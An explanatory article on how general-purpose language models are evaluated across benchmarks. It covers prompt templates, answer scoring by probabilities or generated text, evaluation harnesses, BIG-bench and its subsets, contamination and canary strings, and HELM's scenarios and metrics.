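# Evaluating general-purpose language models across many benchmarks: coverage, scenarios and the comparability of reported scores

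## From a test question to a reported score

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in reply. Researchers use benchmarks to measure what a model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers, and a suite is a collection of benchmarks run and reported together. A metric is the quantity that evaluators compute from the answers, such as the share that are correct. Developers publish tables of these scores with new models, and readers use them to rank the models or pick one for a job.

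One benchmark was often enough for a single-purpose system. A program built to answer questions about a passage of text could be tested on SQuAD, a dataset of such questions, and the score covered most of what the program was for. People ask a general-purpose model to summarise reports, write code and explain tax forms, and a SQuAD score is poor evidence of how well it does most of that. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues describe how testing widened in response, from single datasets to small collections such as SuperGLUE and then to large ones such as BIG-bench, whose tasks came from a community of contributors. No suite can cover every use, and developers picked different benchmarks. Liang and colleagues reviewed the published evaluations of more than 40 models and found that two major ones, Google's T5 and a model from Anthropic, had not been tested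 on a single dataset in common.

Many well-known benchmarks date from a time when researchers trained a system on the benchmark's own training examples and then tested it on the rest. A general-purpose model usually gets no such training. Instead, the evaluator has to turn each item into a prompt. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that the older benchmarks came with no official way to do this. Different groups worked out their own methods.

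A reader of a table of scores therefore needs to know the suite's coverage, meaning which abilities and uses it samples and which it leaves out. The reader also needs to know whether the scores are comparable, meaning that two scores under the same benchmark's name were measured the same way. If they weren't, a gap between them may reflect differences in the testing rather than in the models.

### From item to prompt

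An invented item from a school-science benchmark has the question "Why does ice float on water?" and four options. The correct option in the answer key is the second, "It is less dense than liquid water". The evaluator has already made some choices, such as which version of the benchmark to load and whether to shuffle the options.

Software then wraps the item in a prompt template, the fixed text that stands around every item of the benchmark. The result might look like this:

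```
Answer these science questions.

Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
A. Venus
B. Mars
C. Mercury
D. Earth
Answer: C

Question: Why does ice float on water?
A. It is cold
B. It is less dense than liquid water
C. It contains salt
D. It repels water
Answer:
```

The opening line, the words "Question" and "Answer", and the letters come from the template, and the dataset may contain none of them. The planet question is a few-shot example, a solved item placed before the real one to show the model the task and the form of the answer. This prompt has one example, so it is 1-shot. With five it would be 5-shot, and with none, zero-shot. The evaluator decides how many examples to use, which ones, and in what order.

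Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of model developers, compared how four software libraries present GPQA Diamond to a model. The benchmark is about as simple a case as one could choose, with 198 difficult science questions that each have four options, yet no two libraries used the same set-up. In the table, a system message is text sent to the model before the prompt, often to give it a role, and the temperature controls how random the model's reply is.

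| Library | Instruction in the template | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | Asks for the correct answer and ends with "Let's think step by step" | None | 0 (for models behind an API) |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Think step by step, then close with a line "Answer:" and a letter | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Give the final answer as one of the four letters | None | 1.0 |
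| Groq's openbench | Close with a line "Answer:" and a letter; no request to think first | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

Epoch AI uses a different set-up for its own runs, with zero-shot prompts that ask the model to reason before answering, an empty system message, and the default temperature of each model's API. An API is the interface through which one program queries another, in this case a model on someone else's servers.

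The evaluator then sends the finished prompt to the model. An evaluator who has the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, can run it locally. Otherwise the prompt goes through an API to a provider, the company or server that runs the model. Some items require a series of actions, such as repairing a bug in a large program. For those, the evaluator also needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and instructions and calls it in a loop. The ice question doesn't need a scaffold, but the evaluator still has to decide what to read off from the model, and there are two basic options.

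### Comparing the probabilities of the options

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any text, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. An evaluator can use these probabilities without having the model write anything. For the prompt above, the software looks up the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" after the final "Answer:" and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. If B has a probability of 0.20, A has 0.15 and the other two have less, the item counts as correct, even if most of the probability lies on tokens other than these four letters.

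The options can also compete as whole strings. In the format that Biderman and colleagues call "cloze", the prompt contains the question and the word "Answer:" but no list of options, and the software computes how probable each option's full text is as a continuation. Write x for the prompt and y₁, …, yₘ for the m tokens of an option y. Then

log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁).

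The software joins the prompt x and the option y, leaves off the last token because nothing after it needs predicting, runs the model once on the result, and adds up the log probabilities of the option's tokens. Scoring four options takes at most four runs, or just one if the options are single-token letters, since a single run gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens. In a hybrid format, the prompt lists the options with their letters, but the software compares the log probabilities of the full option strings.

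Each token's log probability is negative or zero, so adding them up can favor an option merely because it is short. Evaluators correct for this in several ways, which can select different answers. The next table applies these corrections to the ice question, using invented log probabilities and assuming that every word is one token. The option with the highest value in each column wins.

| Option | Plain sum | Per token | Per byte | Gain from the question |
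|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is cold | −6.0 | −2.0 | −0.60 | 1.5 |
| It is less dense than liquid water | −8.4 | −1.2 | −0.25 | 11.6 |
| It contains salt | −9.0 | −3.0 | −0.56 | 2.0 |
| It repels water | −7.5 | −2.5 | −0.50 | 4.5 |

The model picks "It is cold" under the plain sum and gets the item wrong. It gets the item right under any of the other three rules, with the same prompt and probabilities. Dividing by the number of tokens makes the score depend on how each model splits text into tokens. Dividing by the number of bytes (one per character in plain English text) avoids this. The last column uses log P(y | x) − log P(y | null), where "null" is an empty prompt or just "Answer:", to measure how much the question raises the probability of the option. For example, if the correct option has a log probability of −20.0 after "Answer:" alone, the gain is −8.4 + 20.0 = 11.6.

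Even a space at the end of the prompt can matter. If the prompt ends in "Answer:" plus a space, the text may be split into tokens differently from how it usually was in the model's training data. To deal with this, lm-evaluation-harness moves the space from the end of the prompt to the start of the option.

### Reading an answer out of generated text

The alternative is to let the model write a reply and then look for the answer in it. To produce a reply, the software chooses a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it reaches a stopping condition. This procedure is called decoding, and its rules are the decoding settings. At a temperature setting of 0, the software always chooses the most probable token. Higher temperatures flatten the probabilities, so less likely tokens come up more often and the same prompt can give different answers on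 different runs. Other settings exclude very improbable tokens or limit the length of the reply. A limit that is too low can cut the reply off before the answer appears.

Suppose the model writes, "Ice is less dense than water, so it floats. The correct option is (B)." A person would mark that as right, but the software usually extracts the answer with a regular expression, a search pattern for text, and if the pattern requires "Answer: B" it finds nothing. The evaluator has to decide whether to give such a reply zero or try a second, more lenient pattern. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI gives no points for an answer in the wrong form, so a model with poor formatting can score below random guessing. Biderman and colleagues object to the usual practice because, without the extraction code or the model's outputs, an outsider can hardly distinguish a model's ability to follow the format from its knowledge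 of the answer. They also object that a pattern that suits the way one model writes its answers may give that model an advantage over others.

The choice of method depends partly on the model. Probabilities suit base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions and may not produce a usable reply even to questions whose answers they have learned. Generated text is closer to the way people use a chatbot, and it allows chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Access often decides the method, because many commercial APIs return few or no token probabilities, and outside evaluators then have to score the generated text.

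Multiple-choice items are popular largely because of what Biderman and colleagues call the "Key Problem". The same idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for detecting that two sentences mean the same thing are language models, which are themselves being tested. A fixed list of options avoids this problem but makes the task rather artificial. Without options, an evaluator can compare the reply with a reference answer, run generated code against a set of tests, or have human experts or a language model grade the reply. If a language model does the grading, the choice of that model is another setting that can differ between two evaluations.

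### From answers to a published number

Each item now has a score of 1 or 0. The most common metric, accuracy, is the average of these scores, but the average can be taken in more than one way. If a model gets 80 of 100 physics questions and 8 of 20 law questions right, its accuracy is 88/120, or 73%, averaged over all questions, but (80% + 40%)/2, or 60%, averaged over the two subjects. The official script for MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects, averages over questions. Even so, papers often omit the method, and readers have to work it out from the scores for each subject, if the paper gives them.

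The evaluator must also decide how many times to run the benchmark. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and reports the average with a standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, while other evaluators report the score from a single run.

A published table usually gives one number beside the names of a model and a benchmark, and omits most of the choices that produced it. Epoch AI sometimes gets scores that differ from other evaluators' scores and has trouble finding out why, because the others often do not report their prompt and temperature. Biderman and colleagues compare the way benchmarks pass from group to group to a game of telephone. A paper will describe its method by citing the set-up of an earlier paper, which may have released no code and only partly described its own method. The same researchers consider publishing the full prompts necessary but not sufficient,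 since a prompt does not show, for instance, how the software extracted the answers.

### Harnesses

Few evaluators write all of this software from scratch. A harness is software that builds prompts, queries models and scores answers across many benchmarks, so an evaluator can test a new model the same way as earlier ones.

The *Language Model Evaluation Harness* (lm-evaluation-harness), from the research group EleutherAI, is one of the best-known evaluation tools. It covers more than 60 academic benchmarks, with hundreds of subtasks and variants, and Hugging Face used it to run its Open LLM Leaderboard. For each benchmark, a task definition specifies the data source, the template, the kind of request to the model and how to process the output. The request may be for the probability of a given string, for generated text, or for perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts a whole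 body of text and involves no questions.

The developers of this harness let the user choose the benchmarks but supply a default procedure for each one. Biderman and colleagues give first priority to a procedure that the organisations training models agree on, ahead of even a clear official implementation by the benchmark's creators. This is partly because they have found people who train models harder to influence than people who evaluate them, and because many organisations that train models do not let outsiders test them in the form that their reports describe, so anyone who wants consistent numbers has to copy the organisations' method.

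HELM, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), is a suite as well as a harness. Its scenarios are use cases defined by a task, a domain and a language, and its creators chose them from a stated taxonomy. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* software gives access to models from many providers through one interface, computes metrics other than accuracy, and lets users inspect individual prompts and responses. It is no longer under active development. According to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained it since 1 June 2026 and will add no new evaluations to its leaderboards.

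The third common harness is *Inspect*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute develops with Meridian Labs. An Inspect evaluation consists of a dataset, a "solver" that produces an answer and a "scorer" that grades it. More than 200 ready-made evaluations are available. The solver can be a single query to the model or a complete agent with tools. According to the Institute's *Solvers* page, a built-in solver for multiple-choice items adds letters to the options, fills in the template and queries the model. It asks the model to reason before answering only if the evaluator turns that option on. Some of the built-in scorers use a language model as the grader. In the Institute's tutorial example, the grader is the model under test unless the evaluator names another.

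A harness keeps the procedure constant for all the models that one evaluator runs with the same settings. The procedure can still vary between evaluators, because each harness has its own templates and defaults, and users can change them. Users of lm-evaluation-harness can change a prompt by editing one line of a configuration file, so by convention they report the task name and code version with each score.

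## BIG-bench: tasks contributed by a research community

The organisers of BIG-bench, the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark, let anyone propose a task, which is in effect a small benchmark. The suite appeared in June 2022 with 204 tasks, on subjects from linguistics and childhood development to biology and software. The number of authors is 444 in Synced's *444 Authors From 132 Institutions Release BIG-bench* and about 450 in later accounts. The benchmark's name refers to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation.

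### How a task got in

Contributors submitted their tasks on GitHub. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for BIG-bench*, each task went through a review and a meta-review, and its contributors had to describe where the data came from and how they had prepared it. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, a news report from the time, mentions three of the organisers' ten selection criteria: a task had to make sense to humans, be unsolved by existing language models, and require more than memorising the internet. The organisers called the suite a "living benchmark" and planned to keep accepting tasks after publication.

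The BIG-bench organizers wanted a wide range of topics and languages, but they set no target for what the whole collection should cover. They also wanted tasks that existing models could not solve, so the selection depended on the models available at the time.

### Tasks as data and tasks as programs

Most of the tasks are files in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. Each file lists inputs and targets, and the software compares the model's answers with the targets. In one task, the model has to guess a film from a row of emojis. One item shows a boy, a pair of glasses and a lightning bolt, and the options are *Harry Potter*, *Shutter Island*, *Inglourious Basterds*, *Die Hard* and *Moonlight*. The file gives *Harry Potter* a score of 1 and the other four 0. In Hugging Face's copy, the input already contains "Q:", "A:" and the word "choice:" before each option, so evaluators who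 use that copy don't have to write a template, which they have to do for many older benchmarks.

Another task presents a chess position as text and requires the model to find the one move that wins the game. To do this, the model has to work out where the pieces are and what moves each can make.

In a third task, the model plays a role in a mock courtroom trial. What each speaker says depends on what others have already said, which a fixed list of inputs and targets can't represent well. BIG-bench therefore also accepts tasks written as Python programs. The program can prompt the model to generate text or get the log probability of a given answer, and it can use one reply to build the next prompt.

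Hugging Face's copy of BIG-bench contains 167 JSON tasks and none of the programmatic tasks. It omits about 37 of the 204 tasks, so an evaluator who runs the whole copy has not run all of BIG-bench.

### One scale for unlike tasks

An accuracy of 60% is poor on a yes-or-no task and might be excellent on the chess task. Before averaging, the organisers converted each task's preferred metric to a common scale. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) has the formula, here multiplied by 100:

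normalised score = 100 × (raw − low) / (high − low)

The low score can be what random guessing would earn, and the high score represents very good performance. One BIG-bench task has multiple-choice questions about Hindu mythology, and random guessing would get 25% of them right. The best model got about 76%. With a low score of 25 and a high score of 100, its rescaled score is 100 × (76 − 25)/75 = 68. A model that did worse than chance would get a negative score.

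Chance is easy to calculate for multiple-choice questions, but the high score is often a matter of judgement. Suppose a task with a low score of 0 measures how closely a model's summary matches a reference text, and a model gets 30 out of 100. The same answers give a normalised score of 30 if the high score is 100, and 50 if someone decides that 60 is already very good and uses that as the high score.

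The organisers also gave the tasks to a team of people, who could search the internet while they worked. On Hindu mythology, the average person scored about 61% and the best scored 100%, so the model's 76% was above the average but below the best. Across the suite, the best model beat the average person on some tasks, but no model beat the best person on any task. Few people know much about Hindu mythology, so the average is a fairly low bar. The best score is a high bar because it comes from whoever did best on that particular task.

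*Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the best models of 2022 averaged less than 20 on the normalised scale, where human experts would score close to 100. Raw accuracies were higher, but much of the raw score was probably guessing. With three solved examples in the prompt, Google's BIG-G models got about 42% on the multiple-choice tasks at their largest size and nearly 33% at their smallest, which had only a few million parameters.

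### Gains and costs of open contribution

Open contribution gave the organisers far more tasks than they could have written themselves. Building a single benchmark can take a lot of work. BBQ, a test of social bias, took eight people six months, or about two person-years, according to Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023). Contributors did this work for BIG-bench, though most of its tasks probably took much less effort than BBQ.

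It also brought in subjects that a central team might never have thought of, such as riddles in Kannada and proverbs in Swahili. The suite is still predominantly English. Its dataset card lists over 1,000 written languages, but a single language-identification task accounts for 1,000 of them.

The quality of the tasks was uneven. When Anthropic's engineers tried to run BIG-bench on the company's own models, they found bugs in several tasks, including BBQ-lite, a variant of BBQ, and eventually implemented BBQ themselves. Some tasks are also very small. A score of 50% on a task with 50 items has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so only a large difference between two models' scores can be distinguished from chance. Before analysing past BIG-bench results in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) removed tasks with fewer than 100 examples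 and tasks on which every model had scored zero. These and other exclusions left 134 tasks.

An average over BIG-bench is also hard to interpret because the mix of tasks reflects what researchers chose to contribute. As Ye and colleagues acknowledge, that mix may not match what people ask models to do in practice. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, said in Asterisk's *Intelligence Testing* that broad suites such as MMLU and BIG-bench are often quite distant from what one wants to use the systems for. HELM started from a taxonomy of uses instead.

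A full run was also too difficult for many groups. Even at Anthropic, a well-funded company, engineers needed considerable effort to install the suite. They struggled to run all 204 tasks in a reasonable time, and making it faster would have meant rewriting it for the company's systems. To identify the most important tasks, they would have had to run all of them, check the results and analyse the outputs at length. They gave up on BIG-bench after this one attempt.

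### BIG-bench Lite

The organisers anticipated part of this problem and offered BIG-bench Lite, a small set of 24 tasks meant to be representative. All 24 are JSON tasks, so an evaluator can run Lite without running any contributor's program.

Ye and colleagues tested how representative it is. They gathered 56,143 results from 51 models in six families and trained a small neural network to predict a score from the model's family and size, the task, and the number of examples in the prompt. They then treated one family as new, giving the network that family's scores on a chosen subset of tasks and using it to predict the scores on all the others. A subset is good if the network can recover most of the missing results from it.

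BIG-bench Lite and BIG-Bench Hard, a later subset of difficult tasks, both recovered the missing results poorly for their size. Sixteen subtasks drawn at random did about as well as the 24 in BIG-Bench Hard. In one case, a small BIG-G model ranked above a GPT-3 model on the scores predicted from BIG-Bench Hard but below it on the full results. The subsets that did best were diverse, with few similar tasks.

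Six model families are a weak basis for choosing a subset, and all six date from 2022 or earlier. BIG-bench Lite, unlike BIG-Bench Hard, was intended to represent the whole suite, but Ye and colleagues could find no published account of how the organisers picked its tasks.

### BIG-Bench Hard and step-by-step prompts

Mirac Suzgun and colleagues released BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH, four months after the full suite. They first dropped tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no human scores, or a metric other than multiple choice or exact match. Then they dropped every task on which the best reported model had beaten the average human rater, which left 23. BBH therefore contains tasks that were hard in 2022 and easy to grade, rather than the hardest 23 in the suite.

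Earlier tests of the models on these tasks had mostly used prompts that asked only for the answer. Suzgun and colleagues put three solved examples before each question and wrote out the reasoning in each. One BBH task is to evaluate logical expressions such as "not ((not not True))". An answer-only example would just give "False", while a step-by-step example states the order of operations, works out the inner bracket, and then gives the answer. With step-by-step prompts, Google's PaLM beat the average rater on 10 of the 23 tasks and OpenAI's Codex on 17, according to figures in *Reactor Mk.1 performances* (2024). The models' earlier failures were therefore partly due to the prompts.

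Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, found evidence that the models had not learned to reason from the examples. They rewrote the examples so that the reasoning was nonsense but the final answers were still correct. In one new example, the reasoning was that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018. Averaged over all the BBH tasks, Codex did almost as well with the nonsensical reasoning as with valid reasoning, and better than with answers alone. Schaeffer and colleagues could afford to test only one model, and they don't know what produces the gain.

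While preparing the experiment, they also found that the original prompts for at least three of the tasks already contained mistakes. One prompt miscopied −41 as −61, then gave the product of −61 and −3 as 123. BBH's creators confirmed the errors and accepted the corrections.

BBH is still in use, and its scores still depend on the settings. Inspect Evals' *BBH*, a version for the Inspect harness that its maintainers updated in February 2026, offers zero-shot, 3-shot answer-only and 3-shot step-by-step modes. The default is answer-only, which leaves out the step-by-step reasoning that raised scores in 2022. This version also splits the 23 tasks into 27 subsets, with 6,511 items in all, and averages over the items. Logical deduction has three subsets and 750 items, so it makes up 11.5% of the final score, compared with 4.3% if the 23 tasks were weighted equally.

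### BIG-Bench Extra Hard

By mid-2024 the best models were scoring close to the maximum on BBH. Anthropic reported 93.1% for Claude 3.5 in June. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, attribute these scores both to rapid improvement in the models and to weaknesses in BBH itself. Eight of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers, and another five have at most five. The questions are short, about 700 characters on average, and many take only a few steps to solve. Some tasks also have shortcuts, such as one about recognising shapes from drawing commands, where the answer is "triangle" whenever there are exactly three commands for drawing a line.

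Kazemi and colleagues, most of them at Google, replaced each of the 23 tasks with a harder one that calls for similar skills. They tested each new task on two of Google's Gemini models and revised it until both scored below 70%. When they made the logical expressions longer by adding clauses, the model they were testing wrote the expression as a line of Python and evaluated it that way. So they replaced some of the "True" and "False" terms with sentences such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which Python can't evaluate.

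The benchmark's difficulty depends on the weaknesses of two particular models, so Kazemi and colleagues warn that comparing those two with other models may not be fair.

They summarised the results with the ordinary average over all questions and the harmonic mean of the task scores, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/score. They added 1 to every score to avoid dividing by zero. A few failures can pull the harmonic mean far below the ordinary average. For example, a model with 60% on one task and 0% on another has an ordinary average of 30 but a harmonic mean of about 2. The table gives selected results, in percent.

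| Model | Average over questions | Harmonic mean over tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 22.3 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.9 | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 34.9 | 6.8 |
| o3-mini (high) | 54.2 | 44.8 |

DeepSeek R1 is well ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash on the first measure and behind it on the second. It scored 76.5% on counting objects but 0% on two other tasks. Some scores in the study are below chance, mostly because a model reached its reply length limit before giving an answer that the software could extract. A zero like this may have more to do with reply length than with the skill being tested.

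The models that reason at length before answering improved unevenly across tasks. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 90% on counting objects, against 6.5% for GPT-4o, but it did worse than GPT-4o on picking the funniest caption for a cartoon (16% against 23%) and on recognising sarcasm.

Scores have since risen. Google's 2026 model card for Gemma 4 on Hugging Face lists 74.4% for the version with 31 billion parameters, well above the best result in the original study. The card lists 19.3% for the older Gemma 3 27B. Kazemi and colleagues measured an average of 18.8% and a harmonic mean of 4.9% for that model, so the card almost certainly uses the ordinary average. Gemma 4's 74.4% is therefore not directly comparable with o3-mini's 44.8%, which is a harmonic mean.

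### The canary string

Everything in BIG-bench, including the answers, was public from the start. Developers collect training text from the internet in bulk, so a model could easily learn the answers during training. To prevent this, the organisers put a canary string, a long sequence of characters that should appear nowhere else, in the task files. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove every document that contains it. The string can also be used to check a trained model. As *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless* describes, a model that can reproduce the string has probably trained on text that contained it.

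The filter works only if developers apply it. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that portions of BIG-bench had been "inadvertently mixed into the training set", and it left the suite out of its results for that reason. One of the most closely watched models therefore had no usable BIG-bench score less than a year after the suite appeared.

Later tests suggest that GPT-4 had learned parts of the tasks as well as the canary string. According to jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), GPT-4-base was tested on 19 tasks and recalled large portions of the code for four of them, including simple arithmetic. The same post reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reproduce the string. In November 2025, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reported that Gemini 3 Pro could as well, and a follow-up post, *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*,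 reported the same of Claude Opus 4.5.

Reproducing the string is weaker evidence than recalling a task. Other benchmarks have included the BIG-bench string in their own markers, and people have quoted it in blog posts about evaluation, so a model may have learned it without seeing any test items. The follow-up post reports that Google chooses to search for the text of benchmark questions rather than filter by canary strings. The post's author considers this the weaker method. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that it is the stronger one, since it also catches questions copied without the string. Such copies are easy to find, as the five data fields that Hugging Face's card lists for each BIG-bench item do not include a canary string. The commenter would still prefer to use both methods, which seems right, because a search for known questions will miss any benchmark left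 off the list.

Another approach is to keep the questions secret. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test of a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks, with the Singapore AI Safety Institute among its partners. The test uses cryptography to prevent Google from later using the questions to improve its models. BIG-bench could hardly have done this, because its contributors submitted their tasks in public.

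## HELM: scenarios chosen from a stated taxonomy

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models released HELM in November 2022, five months after BIG-bench appeared. Whereas BIG-bench's organisers invited tasks and accepted those that met their criteria, Liang and colleagues began HELM with a taxonomy, a classified list of what one might want to test. They then selected a part of it that they could feasibly run and published an account of what they had left out. They argue that the designers of any suite should at least state what is missing.

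They drew up one taxonomy for scenarios and another for metrics.

### Selecting the scenarios

Each scenario has a task, a language and a domain. The domain covers the kind of text, who wrote it or is its subject, and when it was written. The taxonomy has a place for answering questions about clinical notes that doctors write in English today, and for detecting toxic Arabic tweets from Egypt, though HELM contained neither scenario in 2022.

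To choose tasks, Liang and colleagues listed the standard tasks in each of the 22 tracks of a major 2022 conference on language processing. They removed tasks that did not suit models built for English text, such as translation and image captioning, and tasks that few users see directly, such as labelling parts of speech. This left question answering, information retrieval, summarisation, sentiment analysis and toxicity detection. They added a sixth category, "miscellaneous text classification", for the many small sorting jobs people give to models.

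Testing every task in every domain would have been far too much work, so HELM was designed to cover the tasks and the domains separately. Both summarisation datasets contain only news, for instance, while the question-answering datasets include web searches, stories and conversations. Separate coverage could miss problems that arise only when a particular task is combined with a particular domain. For example, a model might detect toxic language well in general but badly in text written by members of a marginalised group.

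Last, the team chose an existing dataset for each scenario, often for practical reasons. They had the engineering time for only one sentiment dataset and chose IMDB, a set of film reviews, because other researchers had already made copies of some reviews, altered to change the correct answer, which allowed an extra test of robustness.

### One scenario from start to finish

CivilComments is HELM's scenario for toxicity detection. It contains readers' comments on 50 English-language news sites from 2015 to 2017, so the kind of text, the writers, the period and the language are all fairly clear. Liang and colleagues chose it over similar datasets because it records which social groups a comment mentions, so they could compare a model's accuracy between groups.

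In one item, a reader challenges someone to show where school education has been "gutted" and ends with "Simply preposterous." The model has to classify the passage as toxic or not. The dataset labels it toxic, which many people would dispute. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that judgements of toxicity depend on who makes them and that standard datasets often give too little context.

Most models did poorly. OPT, a 175-billion-parameter model from Meta, was one of the more accurate models across the suite, but it got 50.1% here, about the same as guessing. Its accuracy was similar for comments that mention Black people (51.3%) and those that mention white people (50.8%). The team then made small changes to the comments, such as adding typos, and scored each comment by the model's worst result across the versions. OPT's accuracy fell to 8.8% for comments that mention Black people and 24.3%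 for those that mention white people.

A model that guessed at random on four versions of each comment would get all four right only about 6% of the time, so we should expect a large drop from any model that is close to guessing. The gap between 8.8% and 24.3% is harder to explain this way.

### Sixteen scenarios by seven metrics

To choose the metrics, Liang and colleagues read the calls for papers of AI conferences and compiled a list of 32 desirable qualities. They sorted these by what an evaluator would need to measure them. Measuring interpretability, for example, usually requires access to the model's internals, and measuring privacy requires knowledge of how the developer built the model. Seven qualities could be measured from only the model's outputs and their probabilities, and these became HELM's metrics. Efficiency also included the energy use and emissions of training where developers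 had published enough to estimate them.

| Metric | What the evaluators compute |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The usual score for the scenario, such as the share of exact matches or the overlap with a reference summary |
| Calibration | How closely the model's probabilities match how often it is right |
| Robustness | Accuracy on the worst of several versions of each item, with changes such as typos |
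| Fairness | The same, with changes of dialect or of words that indicate race or gender; also accuracy by group, where the dataset records groups |
| Bias | How unevenly the model's own text mentions different groups or links them to stereotypes |
| Toxicity | The share of the model's texts that an automatic detector, the Perspective API, flags as toxic |
| Efficiency | The energy and emissions of training, and the time the model takes to respond |

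Calibration matters because a well-calibrated model's doubtful answers can go to a person for checking. If such a model gives 1,000 answers a probability of 0.7 each, about 700 of them should be right. The metric is the expected calibration error. The software sorts the answers by probability, divides them into groups of equal size, and compares each group's accuracy with its average probability:

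error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average probability|

Suppose a model gives four answers with probabilities of 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and two are right. The accuracy is 0.5 and the average probability is 0.15, so the gap is 0.35. It gives four more with probabilities of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and three are right. The accuracy is now 0.75 and the average probability is 0.85, so the gap is 0.10. Each group contains half the answers, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.225. HELM does the same calculation with ten groups.

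The bias metric compares word counts with an even split. If a model's texts contain five male terms and two female ones, the shares are 5/7 and 2/7. Each is 0.214 away from one half, so the score is 0.214. Response time is harder to compare because busy servers can slow a provider's API. HELM therefore gives one estimate that removes such delays and, for models with public architectures, another that assumes they all run on the same hardware.

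HELM's core is a grid of 16 scenarios by 7 metrics. The team filled 98 of the 112 cells, or 87.5%.

| Task | Core scenarios | Cells filled | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 9 | 55 of 63 | Bias and toxicity on four multiple-choice benchmarks |
| Information retrieval | 2 | 14 of 14 | None |
| Summarisation | 2 | 8 of 14 | Calibration, robustness and fairness |
| Sentiment analysis | 1 | 7 of 7 | None |
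| Toxicity detection | 1 | 7 of 7 | None |
| Miscellaneous classification | 1 | 7 of 7 | None |

Most of the missing cells pair a scenario with a metric that doesn't apply to it. For example, a model that only picks an option writes no text that could be toxic. In other cases, the team doubted that the measurement would be valid, as with the effect of typos on a long summary. More than half of the core scenarios are question answering, so an average over all 16 depends heavily on that task and only slightly on sentiment analysis.

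HELM also has 26 "targeted" scenarios outside the grid. They test particular skills and risks, namely linguistic understanding, knowledge, reasoning, the copying of copyrighted text, disinformation, bias and toxicity. One of them measures how well a model predicts English from ten places, including Jamaica, Kenya and Singapore. Liang and colleagues count 21 HELM scenarios that were new or absent from mainstream evaluations of language models.

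### What accuracy alone hid

The clearest example is TNLG v2, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about books and film scripts, it was the third most accurate of the 30 models, with 72.6%. Under the robustness test its score fell to 38.9%, a drop that someone choosing a model from the accuracy column alone would not have seen.

On BBQ, a targeted scenario that tests social bias, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was by far the most accurate model, with 89.5%. The three most accurate models were also the only ones whose answers leaned towards common social prejudices when a question didn't give enough information for an answer. In another targeted scenario, OPT was the best model at predicting tweets by African American users, but it needed about 40% more bits per byte for them than for tweets by white users.

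Exceptions like these were fairly rare, though. Across all scenarios, Liang and colleagues found strong correlations between accuracy, robustness and fairness, so ranking models by one usually gave a similar order to ranking them by another. The relationship between accuracy and calibration varied more by scenario. More accurate models were worse calibrated on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions.

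The usual metrics for summarisation reward similarity to a reference summary. Bommasani, Liang and Lee report in the launch post, *Language Models are Changing AI*, that human raters preferred summaries written by language models to the references in the standard datasets. A model could therefore lose points for writing a better summary than the reference. HELM's grid did not capture this problem, and adding more metrics does not help much if the dataset's answers are poor.

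### Coverage and cost

Before HELM, the 30 models had been evaluated on an average of 17.9% of the 16 core scenarios, even counting every published result Liang and colleagues could find, under any conditions. HELM raised the average to 96.0%. Technical problems with particular models prevented the remaining evaluations. The models came from 12 organisations. Ten were open, 17 were available with restrictions, mostly through a commercial API, and three were closed to the public.

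The 17.9% measures how much earlier testing overlapped with HELM's list, not how much testing developers had done. The same review found 405 datasets in use across the major papers on language models. Several of the 16 core scenarios had never been used on any of the 30 models, so the starting figure was bound to be low.

A more important gain was that HELM tested all the models under the same conditions. Each model got the same prompts with five solved examples, and HELM also tested how much the prompt format matters. To save money, the team used 1,000 items from a dataset instead of the full test set and repeated each test with only three selections of solved examples. HELM warns that, as a result, some differences between models may not be statistically significant.

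The evaluation took 4,939 runs, each of one model on one scenario. It used 17.4 million queries and about 12.2 billion tokens, or roughly 2.5 million tokens per run. Commercial API fees came to $38,001, and the open models needed about 19,500 GPU hours. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the project took a team of 50 a year. Even if most worked part-time, their labour probably cost far more than the API fees.

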